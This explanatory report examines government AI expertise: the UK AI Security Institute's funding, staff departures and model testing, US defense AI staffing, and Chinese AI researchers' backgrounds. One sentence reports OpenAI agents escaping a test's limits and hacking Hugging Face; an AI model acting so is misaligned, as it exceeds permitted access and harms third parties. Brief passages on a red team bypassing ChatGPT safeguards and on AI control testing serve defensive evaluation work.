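The institute has also handled ties to developers differently from the American center, where the White House removed Collin Burns over his past job at Anthropic. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who co-founded the institute and became its chair, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, a choice he called "expensive". The New York Times put Anthropic's value at about $4 billion in early 2023 and reported that it could soon reach $900 billion. At those valuations, shares worth $10,000 in 2023 would have grown to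 about $2.25 million, before accounting for any new shares the company issued. The sale removed a direct financial conflict and let the institute keep Hogarth's knowledge of the industry.

### Funding and headcount

By June 2026, UK AISI had a budget of £66 million (about $88 million) per financial year, roughly nine times the American center's regular budget. It also had priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. The New York Times reported total government backing of £360 million. That equals about five and a half years of funding at the 2026 rate, and the institute was then less than three years old, so the total presumably includes money for future years.

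Salaries probably take up a fairly small part of the institute's funding. If it paid 100 people its £145,000 maximum and the full pension contribution, the cost would be about £17 million a year before payroll taxes, or a quarter of its funding. The rest has to cover computing, research grants, and policy and operations staff, but the institute could evidently afford to pay some researchers more. The pay ceiling limits its offers to everyone except senior leaders.

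HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) confirmed on October 24 that the institute would receive an additional £120 million. Spread over three years, this would raise its annual funding by about 60 percent, to £106 million. Spread over five, it would raise it by 36 percent, to £90 million. The £500 million that ministers have quoted from the same Budget also pays for cyber defenses and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

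It is hard to tell how fast the staff is growing. The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees in May 2026. In June the institute said it had more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. The newspaper may have left out those teams, or one of the figures may be imprecise. In October the institute still gave the figure as "over 100", while describing itself as "scaling quickly".

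On October 12 UK AISI listed eight technical openings, but four were only calls for expressions of interest. In November its careers page showed no open technical roles except a workplace technology engineer to work on the institute's own systems. This could be an ordinary gap between hiring rounds, but the October money had not yet led to a visible surge in hiring.

### Who has left

The institute has lost or replaced most of its best-known leaders, several of them in 2026.

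| Person | Position | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Co-creator | Left the civil service in August 2024 |
| Yarin Gal | First research director | Had given up the post by November 2026 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist | Left in 2026 to start a nonprofit |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director | Henry de Zoete was director by September 2026 |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | Gave up the full-time job in September 2026 and became vice-chair |

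Rajkumar had spent two years advising the government on technology policy, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Irving gave family reasons for returning to the San Francisco Bay Area and planned to remain an adviser. Leung also cited personal circumstances. Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) adds that she would take a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution, and that the government would appoint a new prime ministerial adviser "in due course".

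It is less clear when and why Gal left. Chris Summerfield, who came from Oxford, was research director by June 2026, but in October the institute invited interest in a research director job. It may have been looking for Irving's successor, since Irving had asked experienced research directors to "come and do my job". Two directors, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, now run the institute.

Other staff left with Irving. In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the institute's alignment team, which studies how to make AI systems behave as intended, were joining a small research group called Timaeus to form a nonprofit. It was first called Sequent and is now called Resolution. Its founding team includes Irving and two members of the alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, and more of their colleagues have joined. It aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

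Resolution has a $160 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving, nearly twice what UK AISI receives in a year. It pays much more than nonprofits and universities normally do, though it can't match the shares that frontier developers give their staff. A public institute therefore has to compete for safety researchers with well-funded charities as well as companies, and the charities may be the stronger rivals because they can offer similar work, better pay and fewer government rules.

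None of the people in the table is known to have left for a frontier developer. Tom Reed, who worked mostly on pre-deployment evaluation, went to a think tank and then became a podcast host at 80,000 Hours. But a handful of prominent cases isn't enough to estimate a turnover rate, and departures of ordinary researchers attract little attention. If 15 of 100 technical staff left each year, outsiders might notice only two or three.

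### How far behind open-weight models are

The institute relies on a permanent technical staff for results such as its estimate of how far open-weight models trail the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so the lag roughly measures how much time defenders have between when a hacking ability first appears and when anyone can download a model that has it.

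To measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, evaluators give both the same hacking tasks, including attacks on simulated networks. They then match each open model with closed models that performed about as well and count the months between release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months.

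| Estimate | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, most of 2025 | Leading models | 6–10 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| UK AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4–5, from release dates |

The third row comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses Epoch AI's own index of hacking ability. The two estimates overlap, although Epoch's is less consistent with the gap having shrunk. CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind doesn't contradict them, because it covered the model's general abilities.

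The December result is a small test of the July estimate. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 dates from June 2026. If the lag was still four to seven months, an open-weight model should have matched it between October 2026 and January 2027. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the two models performed similarly on three new simulated networks, and that neither completed the hardest one. The institute concluded that the gap had "broadly held" while the models that anyone can download had become more capable.

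The new networks have stronger security than the institute's earlier ones. This matters because the network in the July test of Kimi K3, which the institute ran with CAISI, had no defenders. Models improve quickly enough to make a good test obsolete within months, so someone has to keep building harder tests and running older models on them for comparison. A consultant hired for a single evaluation could not easily do this.

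The estimate still has limits. It compares released models, so the lag behind the models companies use internally is longer. Mythos 5 also wasn't Anthropic's most capable model by December. A lag in months doesn't measure the difference in capability, since six months can bring a small improvement or a very large one. The Decoder notes that open models are much cheaper to run, so an attacker with a fixed budget might get more out of the weaker model.

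### Testing Anthropic's models

The institute's best-known work in 2026 was its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model in April but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The institute was the only government organization outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement.

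The institute judged Mythos substantially more capable at offensive hacking than any model it had tested, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). Evaluators tested separate skills and long attacks, in which a model must chain many steps together. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, like the one in the Kimi K3 test, models from Anthropic and OpenAI worked much faster than a skilled human. The institute later described the gains by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on long attacks as among the largest it had seen.

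Ministers used the findings almost at once. On April 15, in *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned business leaders that AI models were becoming able to do hacking work that had required rare expertise. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, also said that many other countries wanted to learn from the institute, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The government would have known about the danger from Anthropic's own published warnings about Mythos, but the institute gave it a second opinion from outside the company selling the model.

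The red team tests whether a model's safeguards stop people from misusing its capabilities. Davies and his colleagues got past the protections on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. The New York Times reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. The institute passes the details to the developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back.

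The institute has developed defenses against some dangers, as well as testing those that companies have built. Irving recalls that when it began work on *AI control*, which means limiting the harm that a misbehaving model could do, no company had such measures in place. Staff divided into two sides, one inventing defenses and the other attacking them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitoring systems of this general kind, though Irving doesn't claim that the institute caused this.

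### No legal powers

The institute isn't a regulator and can't require companies to hand over their models, so all of this testing depends on their consent. According to the New York Times, the institute's researchers don't receive information about how developers train their top models. The institute says it has "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be true if companies discuss their general methods but withhold the details.

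The weakness of the arrangement became a political issue within months of the Mythos success. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organizations given access to both Mythos and Anthropic's later model Fable before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By September, the Financial Times was reporting that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report with the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, in the House of Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. If the report is right, even the company behind the institute's best-known evaluation can refuse it access, though one refusal wouldn't mean that cooperation had broken down.

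In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the committee, pressed the government on whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Ritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and argues that the case for such rules has become much stronger since.

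The institute's defenders reply that cooperation gets results. Davies told the New York Times that developers "actually strengthen their system with us". Irving argues that technical advice has shaped important policy choices, often out of public view, and that governments are well placed to coordinate companies that would otherwise race one another. Developers may also share more with an organization that can't fine them. These are good reasons to think voluntary testing is useful, but they leave open what the government would do if a developer with a dangerous model refused to take part.

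The institute's work is hard for outsiders to judge because it shares some research only with companies and selected government agencies. Its relations with Parliament have also been uneven. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained that the committee he chairs had asked in July to meet the institute and got no confirmation for almost two months. The institute then proposed a date when members would be away.

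Officials may also grow too close to the companies. Onwurah objected in her letter that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while continuing to chair ARIA, a public body that funds research. Clifford belongs to the same small group of people as the institute's staff, though he doesn't work there. Under the government's October package, a new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, which adds to the government's dependence on two companies whose models UK AISI tests.

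On November 29, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that companies were using AI to build their next models. Burnham read two passages to a parliamentary committee the next day, and Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) reproduces them. In one, the directors believe, though with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Neither passage discusses the institute's own capacity to keep up with the technology.

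Burnham responded by giving the institute more to do. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) commits the institute to publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. It also offers the institute's help to other countries and to companies that want independent evaluations. Burnham wants outside experts to check how developers manage risks, and suggested placing some of them inside the laboratories. For now he has only asked companies to cooperate. If they all accept, the institute's staff of little more than 100 could have several new jobs just after losing its chief scientist and its full-time chief technology officer.

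The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through the EU AI Office, legal powers to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines. The office still needs researchers who can interpret what it receives, and it recruits under tighter rules than UK AISI does. EU institutions normally hire only citizens of member countries and pay them on fixed scales. The office would therefore struggle to recruit an American like Davies, or a British researcher leaving Google DeepMind in London.

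## AI specialists in US defense, intelligence and energy agencies

Much of the US government's technical work on AI happens in the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies. The Commerce Department's testing center, with perhaps 20 to 30 staff, does only a small part. None of the defense, energy or intelligence agencies publishes a count of its AI researchers, and the Defense Department may not know how many it has.

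Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported in *Actions Needed to Improve DOD's Workforce Management* (2023) that the Department of Defense couldn't fully identify who was part of its AI workforce or which jobs needed AI skills. The department had written descriptions of AI jobs but hadn't marked those jobs in its personnel databases. It promised to do so by September 2026, but a year before the deadline it had given the GAO no update.

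### Who builds, tests and buys

AI specialists in government may build, test or buy AI systems. Builders choose the data and training method, run the training, and work out what went wrong. Testers write tasks that show what a finished model can do, and interpret the results. Buyers turn an agency's need into written requirements, compare offers and negotiate terms, such as who may use the data. They need less technical experience than testers, but they must be able to tell when a demonstration is misleading.

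| Body | Main work | Best public staff figure | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief Digital and AI Office | Buys and adapts, with some testing | No total; 3 of 10 "Responsible AI" posts filled | February 2026 |
| DARPA | Pays others to build, and sets the tests | Nearly 100 program managers, in all fields | Undated |
| Defense Innovation Unit | Buys | None for AI | – |
| Army, Navy and Air Force laboratories | Build and test | None for AI | – |
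| NSA's AI Security Center | Tests and advises | None | – |
| Energy Department laboratories | Build and test | About 40,000 technical staff, in all fields | November 2025 |

The Energy Department gave the figure of 40,000 when it launched the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up science with AI. The figure includes people who work on batteries, particle physics and nuclear warheads, so it doesn't show how many work on AI. Contractors run 16 of the department's 17 national laboratories, so those 16 can hire outside civil service rules. Laboratory staff also have information that companies can't legally have. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that it had worked with the department's nuclear weapons agency to build a filter for dangerous conversations about nuclear technology. A company without access to weapons secrets would have trouble identifying those conversations.

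The military laboratories also do their own research, and the Naval Research Laboratory has had an AI center since the early 1980s. A rough count of their AI researchers could be made from published papers, but it would miss anyone who does only classified work.

The National Security Agency set up its AI Security Center in 2023 to protect AI systems from theft and attack. The center publishes guidance, sometimes with the Commerce Department's center, but does not disclose its headcount, so the public cannot know how many people do the technical work behind the NSA director's decisions on which models are "covered frontier models".

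The Defense Innovation Unit buys commercial technology for the military, mostly from companies that don't normally sell to it. Its leadership changed again in October 2026, when Owen West took leave to help with a new push on autonomous warfare and Travis Metz took over, according to *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’* (Vincent, 2026).

### The Pentagon's AI office since 2025

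The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is the best documented of these bodies, largely because so many people have left it. The Defense Department created it by merging several earlier technology teams, and it reached full strength in 2022. It ran Advana, which combines data on logistics, money and readiness, and Maven, which uses AI to find objects of interest in military imagery.

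In spring 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) lost its heads of mission analytics and advanced command and control, its acting head of acquisitions, and the director of its Defense Digital Service, along with her team. DefenseScoop's *CDAO’s future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* quotes an official who called the organization "clearly in crisis". The office wouldn't say how many employees had accepted the Trump administration's offers to leave early. DefenseScoop also found in fiscal 2026 budget documents that the office had closed its chief technology officer's directorate.

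The departures did the clearest damage to Advana. The platform had more than 72,000 users by 2023 and was struggling to handle the load, so the office paused development in 2024 and planned a ten-year, $15 billion contract to bring in more companies. According to Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform* (2025), it then lost two top architects and their supporting staff, "nearly 60 percent of its workers". The figure could refer to the whole office or only the Advana team. Promised upgrades fell behind schedule, and in July 2025 the department put the contract on hold.

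Losing a few people mattered because the work depended on what they knew. They had to find data scattered across the military and get each source through a security review, which can take months. Contractors can write the software but can't easily do this work. The Pentagon told Defense One that claims of dysfunction were "unfounded", and most critics spoke anonymously. Some of the delay also predates the cuts. But the department stopped the contract, and nobody has offered a better explanation than the staff shortage.

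In August 2025 the department moved the office under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. It had previously reported to the deputy secretary, the department's second-ranking official. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the general who led the office's predecessor, said the move signaled to the force that AI wasn't a priority. Supporters expected the move to bring closer ties between research and use. Andrew Mapes, the office's deputy chief, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change let the office move faster.

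The office also kept changing leaders. Douglas Matty took charge in April 2025 and left in December, and Mapes filled in until Cameron Stanley arrived from Amazon Web Services. Meanwhile, Michael was trying to "rebuild talent". He set aside time on what he called "recruiting Tuesdays" to call and interview candidates himself, according to Vincent (2025), in *An early look at the Pentagon’s plan to deliver AI at scale*.

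By May 2026 the office could report rapid growth in users. Stanley (2026) told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* that 1.2 million people had used GenAI.mil, the department's site for commercial AI models, and that Maven's software had more than 50,000 users. Those figures don't measure how useful the tools were, but they make it hard to argue that the office had stopped functioning.

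Its oversight work was going much worse. GAO's *Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD* (2026) explains that the office's Responsible AI Division is supposed to build trust in military AI through testing and monitoring. The division had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the audit, adds that the office was unlikely to fill the others during its restructuring. The department's council on responsible AI didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and 29 of 64 planned tasks were still incomplete in April 2026.

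The office therefore did better at distributing products that companies had already built than at rebuilding a data platform or checking how AI systems behaved, which required its own specialists. The department's priorities may partly explain this, since its January 2026 strategy stressed speed.

In November 2026 the Defense Department renamed its frontier AI organization the Super Intelligence Office. The office's website used to carry biographies of nine leaders and now lists two. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) cites a source who said that the officer in charge of Maven's software had left that post and that several other senior jobs were empty. The Pentagon would not say who was running the program.

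### How DARPA directs research with 100 managers

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has no laboratories of its own. It has about 220 government employees, including nearly 100 program managers who oversee some 250 programs. Its budget is roughly $4 billion a year, so each manager directs an average of about $40 million of research.

A program manager usually comes from a university, a company or a military laboratory and stays for three to five years. To start a program, the manager has to answer questions that a director of the agency wrote in the 1970s. The manager must explain, without jargon, what the program is trying to do, how people do it today, what is new in the approach, what it will cost, and how progress will be tested midway and at the end. If the agency's leaders approve, the manager invites proposals, chooses several competing teams and sets targets for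 each phase. A separate group often runs the tests, and the manager can drop teams that miss their targets.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, followed a version of this method. DARPA required teams to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The organizers planted flaws in real programs, so they knew the right answers and DARPA could judge the results without building a competing system. In the final, the teams' systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, and a team led by Georgia Tech won the $4 million first prize.

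Fixed terms help with recruiting, because a researcher can run a large program and then go back to a university or company. They also bring in people with recent knowledge. But if the average stay is four years, about 25 of every 100 managers leave each year, and some programs get a new manager partway through.

The method also depends on outside teams wanting the agency's money. In AI security and reliability, where universities still do much of the work, $40 million can attract many of the best groups. The same sum has little influence over frontier models. Stanley told Congress that frontier developers raised more than $120 billion in 2025, about 30 times DARPA's whole budget.

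### The 2025 contracts with frontier developers

In June and July 2025, CDAO signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The combined maximum of $800 million is less than 1 percent of what frontier developers raised that year. The Defense Department initially committed much less than the maximum. For example, OpenAI's agreement began with just under $2 million.

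Stanley gave the reasoning in his testimony, saying the department should use commercial innovation rather than compete with it. The office signed the deals as "other transaction" agreements, which avoid most normal purchasing rules. These agreements once took years to award, but he said the office had cut this to as little as 45 days.

As the contracting office, CDAO set the requirements, at least formally, but those it made public were extremely broad. The notice for OpenAI's agreement described the work as prototyping "frontier AI capabilities" for both warfighting and office work. That is too vague to test anything against, so someone must have settled the details later, and the department hasn't said whether its own staff or the companies did. In December 2025 Michael sorted the likely uses into office work, intelligence and warfighting, but didn't explain how the existing deals would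 support them. The department seems to have bought access first and worked out much of what it wanted afterward. That can be sensible with a technology that changes every few months, provided someone competent checks what the companies deliver.

No public record shows who did that checking. CDAO had an AI assessment division, and CDAO's *Leadership* page credits the division's former head, David Jin, with developing the department's approach to evaluating large language models. Jin is well qualified to judge these models, but his later jobs were to get people to use them. He led the rollout of GenAI.mil and became acting head of the office's enterprise work.

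The Pentagon's independent office for operational testing, which checks whether weapons and other systems work in realistic conditions, had also shrunk. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Its staffing later partly recovered.

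Testers elsewhere in the military have also had trouble. In GAO's survey of ten parts of the department, the Air Force said that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. The Marine Corps said the department's Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems. Each answer covered only one AI project, so the answers don't show how common these problems are. The department may also be slow to learn from its purchases. In a separate review, its officials told GAO that department policy didn't require them to collect lessons on matters such as contract terms and testing requirements.

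The department's strongest way to pressure a developer is to stop buying from it. Its January 2026 strategy called for models without company rules that might limit lawful military use. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the department labeled the company a supply chain risk. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic was still fighting the label in court in October. The department could do this because three other developers sold similar models, though it couldn't have built a replacement itself.

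That may change if the department carries out another part of Stanley's plan. He told Congress that the department intends to build national computing centers of at least 100 megawatts each, which could train the largest models on classified data. In his statement, he didn't say how many researchers this would take or where they would come from. The office has advertised for a "hands-on" *Chief AI Architect* to build systems for training and running models, but none of the nine leaders' biographies on its old website mentioned training a frontier model. Private companies could train the models for the department, which would then own the computers but still depend on the companies' staff.

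### Technology executives in uniform

In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve, a rank that career officers usually reach after about 16 years. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer. The Army put them in a unit called Detachment 201 to advise it on adopting technology. The executives kept their private jobs.

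Critics objected that the officers would be advising a customer of their companies. Palantir built the Maven software, and the department announced its agreement with OpenAI three days after the ceremony. The Army replied that it would keep the officers away from business involving their employers. Federal law also bars officers from taking part in specific decisions that affect their own finances.

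Those rules work fairly well for contracts but much less well for general advice. An executive who urges the Army to buy more commercial software, or to trust AI agents with more tasks, isn't recommending a particular company, yet their employer could profit greatly from the advice. The advice might also be correct, but an army with few specialists of its own is badly placed to judge whether it is, even though such an army most needs outside advice.

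At the planned 120 hours or so a year each, the four would together work about 480 hours, less than a quarter of one full-time job. Only McGrew was best known for running research at a frontier developer. The same objection applies to Project Meridian, a 2026 study of autonomous warfare that Hegseth asked Elon Musk, Palmer Luckey and Newt Gingrich to lead. Musk and Luckey both founded companies that sell to the military.

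### Are federal scientists too old?

In testimony to Congress for the Institute for Progress, Fist (2025) argued that government needs people who have worked on frontier models, many of whom are in their twenties. He noted that the median age of federal scientists and engineers is over 45, compared with 25 on the Manhattan Project and 28 on the Apollo program.

The federal figure comes from official statistics. The Manhattan Project figure comes from a post on X, which gives 25 as the average age, not the median. The Apollo figure comes from a short article about the moon landing, and the number usually refers to the flight controllers in Houston, who were a tiny part of the program.

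Even if all three numbers are right, they describe different kinds of workforce. If an agency hires the same number of 25-year-olds every year and keeps them all until they retire at 65, its median age will be 45, even though every new hire is young. If everyone instead leaves after five years, the median will be between 27 and 28. The Manhattan Project recruited most of its people within about three years, in wartime, and many of its younger technicians were drafted soldiers. Its leaders were older, including Robert Oppenheimer, who was 38 when the Army chose him to direct Los Alamos.

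Many of the Manhattan Project's scientists weren't federal employees. The University of California ran Los Alamos, and the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford. The closest equivalents to those scientists today work at the Energy Department's contractor-run laboratories, whose staff the federal median excludes.

The comparison shows that the civil service has relatively few people at the age when many AI researchers do their best-known work. It doesn't show that older scientists are worse at testing models, or that hiring younger ones would fix much. The federal figure covers every kind of scientist and engineer, including Forest Service biologists, so it doesn't measure whether an AI testing team can recruit someone who trained a frontier model last year.

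## China's AI researchers in companies, universities, state laboratories and the military

China's leading AI models come from companies, as American ones do. Of the 30 notable models that Stanford HAI credits to China for 2025, Alibaba had a part in 11, DeepSeek in four, and ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.ai in three each. No state laboratory is among the twenty organizations with the most models, so none can have had a part in more than one. So the people who know most about Chinese frontier models don't work for the government either, but the Chinese government can put much stronger pressure on them than the American and British governments can on theirs.

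### The people credited on DeepSeek's models

The most detailed evidence on the backgrounds of China's AI researchers comes from DeepSeek, because it credits nearly everyone who contributes to its papers. In February 2025, Zegart and Johnston searched the OpenAlex catalog for the 223 contributors to DeepSeek's first five papers. They found 211, of whom 201 had a usable record of where they had studied or worked. Of those 201, 111 (55 percent) had been only at Chinese institutions, and 49 had been at an American one at some point.

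The Hoover Institution repeated the study in June 2026 with two more papers, on the V3.2 and V4 models. Of the 271 contributors with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their entire careers in China. Another 85 had no known affiliations. Including them, the share would be 65 percent if all had spent their careers in China and 41 percent if none had. The higher end is more likely, because the people with missing histories in the first study had published very little and were probably junior.

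The share with American experience rose from 24 percent in the first study to 30 percent (80 people) in the update. This is slightly at odds with the update's emphasis on China's growing independence, though the update also used a stricter rule for whom to include.

Both studies probably overstate foreign experience, because OpenAlex mixes up people who share a name. The first study lists Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, among people who had moved repeatedly between China and the United States, but he studied at Zhejiang University and then ran investment funds in China. Another core contributor is recorded as having worked for a British branch of Pharmaron, a drug research company, and a third at a Japanese university best known for pharmacy. These affiliations could be real, but they more likely belong to other people with the same names.

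The records also change too much from year to year. The same 31 people contributed to all five of the original papers and to all seven in the expanded set. In 2025, 14 of them appeared to have spent their whole careers in China. A year later only 10 did, although DeepSeek had kept crediting all 31 on its papers. Changes in the catalog most likely explain the drop.

A credit on a DeepSeek paper doesn't prove that someone still works there, so the company may have kept less of its core team over the two years than the credits suggest. Luo Fuli, one of the 31, had moved to the phone maker Xiaomi by late 2025.

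The Economist checked degrees instead of affiliations and found that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had a degree from outside China. This is compatible with the Hoover figures, since a visiting student or an intern can have a foreign affiliation without a foreign degree. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* goes further, describing a team "entirely educated in China". That may be true of the core R1 team, but it is too strong a claim about everyone DeepSeek credits.

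Zegart and Johnston also argue that the United States trains Chinese researchers and then fails to keep them. Of the 49 people with American experience, 31 had only one year of it. Nine had stayed five years or longer, and only three of those were still at American institutions. In the 2026 update, 70 percent of all contributors who had moved between countries ended up in China.

DeepSeek's author list can't show what share of US-trained Chinese researchers stay in the United States, because it includes only people who worked on a Chinese company's models. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers train in the United States, 900 stay, 100 go home, and DeepSeek hires 20 of those 100. A study of DeepSeek's list would find that all 20 returned to China, even though 90 percent of the original group stayed in the United States. To measure retention, researchers have to start with people in the United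 States and track where they go, as Sheehan and Zhuang did.

The author list is fairly good evidence that a company can build a leading model mostly with people who trained in China. That was much less obvious before 2025.

### Other companies and their universities

Evidence on DeepSeek's rivals is thinner and mostly comes from companies that were about to sell shares. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models and also uses the name Z.ai, had 74 percent of its staff in research and development, according to GMT8 Press' *New stock news* (2025). MiniMax had 385 employees in September 2025, with an average age of 29 and almost the same share in research and development (Deep News' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025)). Its research and development staff of about 285 included engineers who build apps as well as people who train models.

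Alibaba and ByteDance are far larger, but there is no good public count of their model researchers. Spending is a poor guide to how many researchers a company has. Zhipu's research budget grew from 84 million yuan in 2022 to about 2.2 billion yuan ($300 million) in 2024, but much of the increase probably went on computing.

Several of these companies grew out of universities. Zhipu was founded in 2019 and incubated at Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to Caixin Global (2025). Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot in 2023, earned his first degree at Tsinghua and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon. Stanford HAI credits Tsinghua with four notable models for 2025. Only one notable model worldwide came from academia alone that year, so at least three of Tsinghua's four must have been joint projects.

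Zegart and Johnston found that 20 DeepSeek contributors had ties to Peking University and 16 had ties to Tsinghua. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research organization, had direct ties to 18, or 53 counting its 153 affiliated institutes. They call the academy the "strategic center of gravity", which seems somewhat overstated for a federation of that size. But its ties to DeepSeek do mean that the state paid for the research training of many people who now work for a private company.

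The evidence on Chinese researchers is weakest on pay. The Economist reports that the Qiming Plan, a government program to bring researchers home, offers salaries above 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), plus research grants and help with housing. That is about half the maximum GS-15 salary in Washington, though living costs are lower in most Chinese cities. Companies pay their top researchers much more. Chinese media reported in late 2024 that Xiaomi had offered Luo Fuli about 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) a year. As with Meta, reporters hear about the largest offers, and there is no equivalent of the American payroll data to show what an ordinary researcher at Alibaba earns.

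### Moving between China and the United States

Most Chinese researchers who were already established in the United States have stayed. Of the 100 people Sheehan and Zhuang followed from 2019 to 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had left for Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. The 87 consisted of 41 people at companies, 40 professors and six doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. Many had moved from a university to a company.

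With a sample of 100, the true share leaving for China could be from about 5 to 18 percent. Sheehan and Zhuang also classify institutions by where they are headquartered, so someone who moved to Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would count as having stayed. Neither problem is large enough to overturn the result.

A few departures can still matter a great deal. The ten who left include two start-up founders, two people who took senior jobs at large technology companies and five professors at leading universities. One of the founders is Yang, whose company, Moonshot, has since raised more than a billion dollars. Its models were among those that the British and American testing institutes thought worth evaluating before the weights were released.

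The bigger change is that younger researchers increasingly never leave China. The Paulson Institute, a think tank, studied samples of authors at the NeurIPS conference in 2019 and 2022. The Economist applied the same method to 600 papers from 2025, with almost 4,000 authors.

| Authors at NeurIPS | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from a Chinese university | 29% | Nearly half | Half |
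| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Working at US institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree, share working in China | About a third | 58% | 68% |
| Of those at US institutions, share with a Chinese first degree | 27% | 38% | 35% |

The first four rows come from Sheehan and Zhuang and The Economist, and the 2022 figure in the last row comes from KrASIA. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that, of the ten universities where authors most often took their first degree, nine were Chinese and none was British.

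The American position is better than these percentages suggest. Researchers with Chinese first degrees at US institutions fell from about 16 percent of all authors in 2019 to 11 percent in 2025, but their number probably more than doubled, while China's numbers grew much faster. The conference accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and more than 5,000 in 2025, and the average paper had more authors in 2025.

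The conference data may also overstate China's strength. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to get promoted, while many of the strongest researchers in America work for companies that publish little. A researcher who leaves Stanford for OpenAI and stops publishing drops out of the American count, while one who joins Alibaba, which publishes more, remains in the Chinese count.

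The Economist projects that by 2028 China could have twice as many top researchers as the United States. This would happen if China's share rose by another nine points, to 46 percent, and America's fell by another ten, to 22 percent. But the projection assumes that companies' publishing habits will stay the same, and they have been changing quickly.

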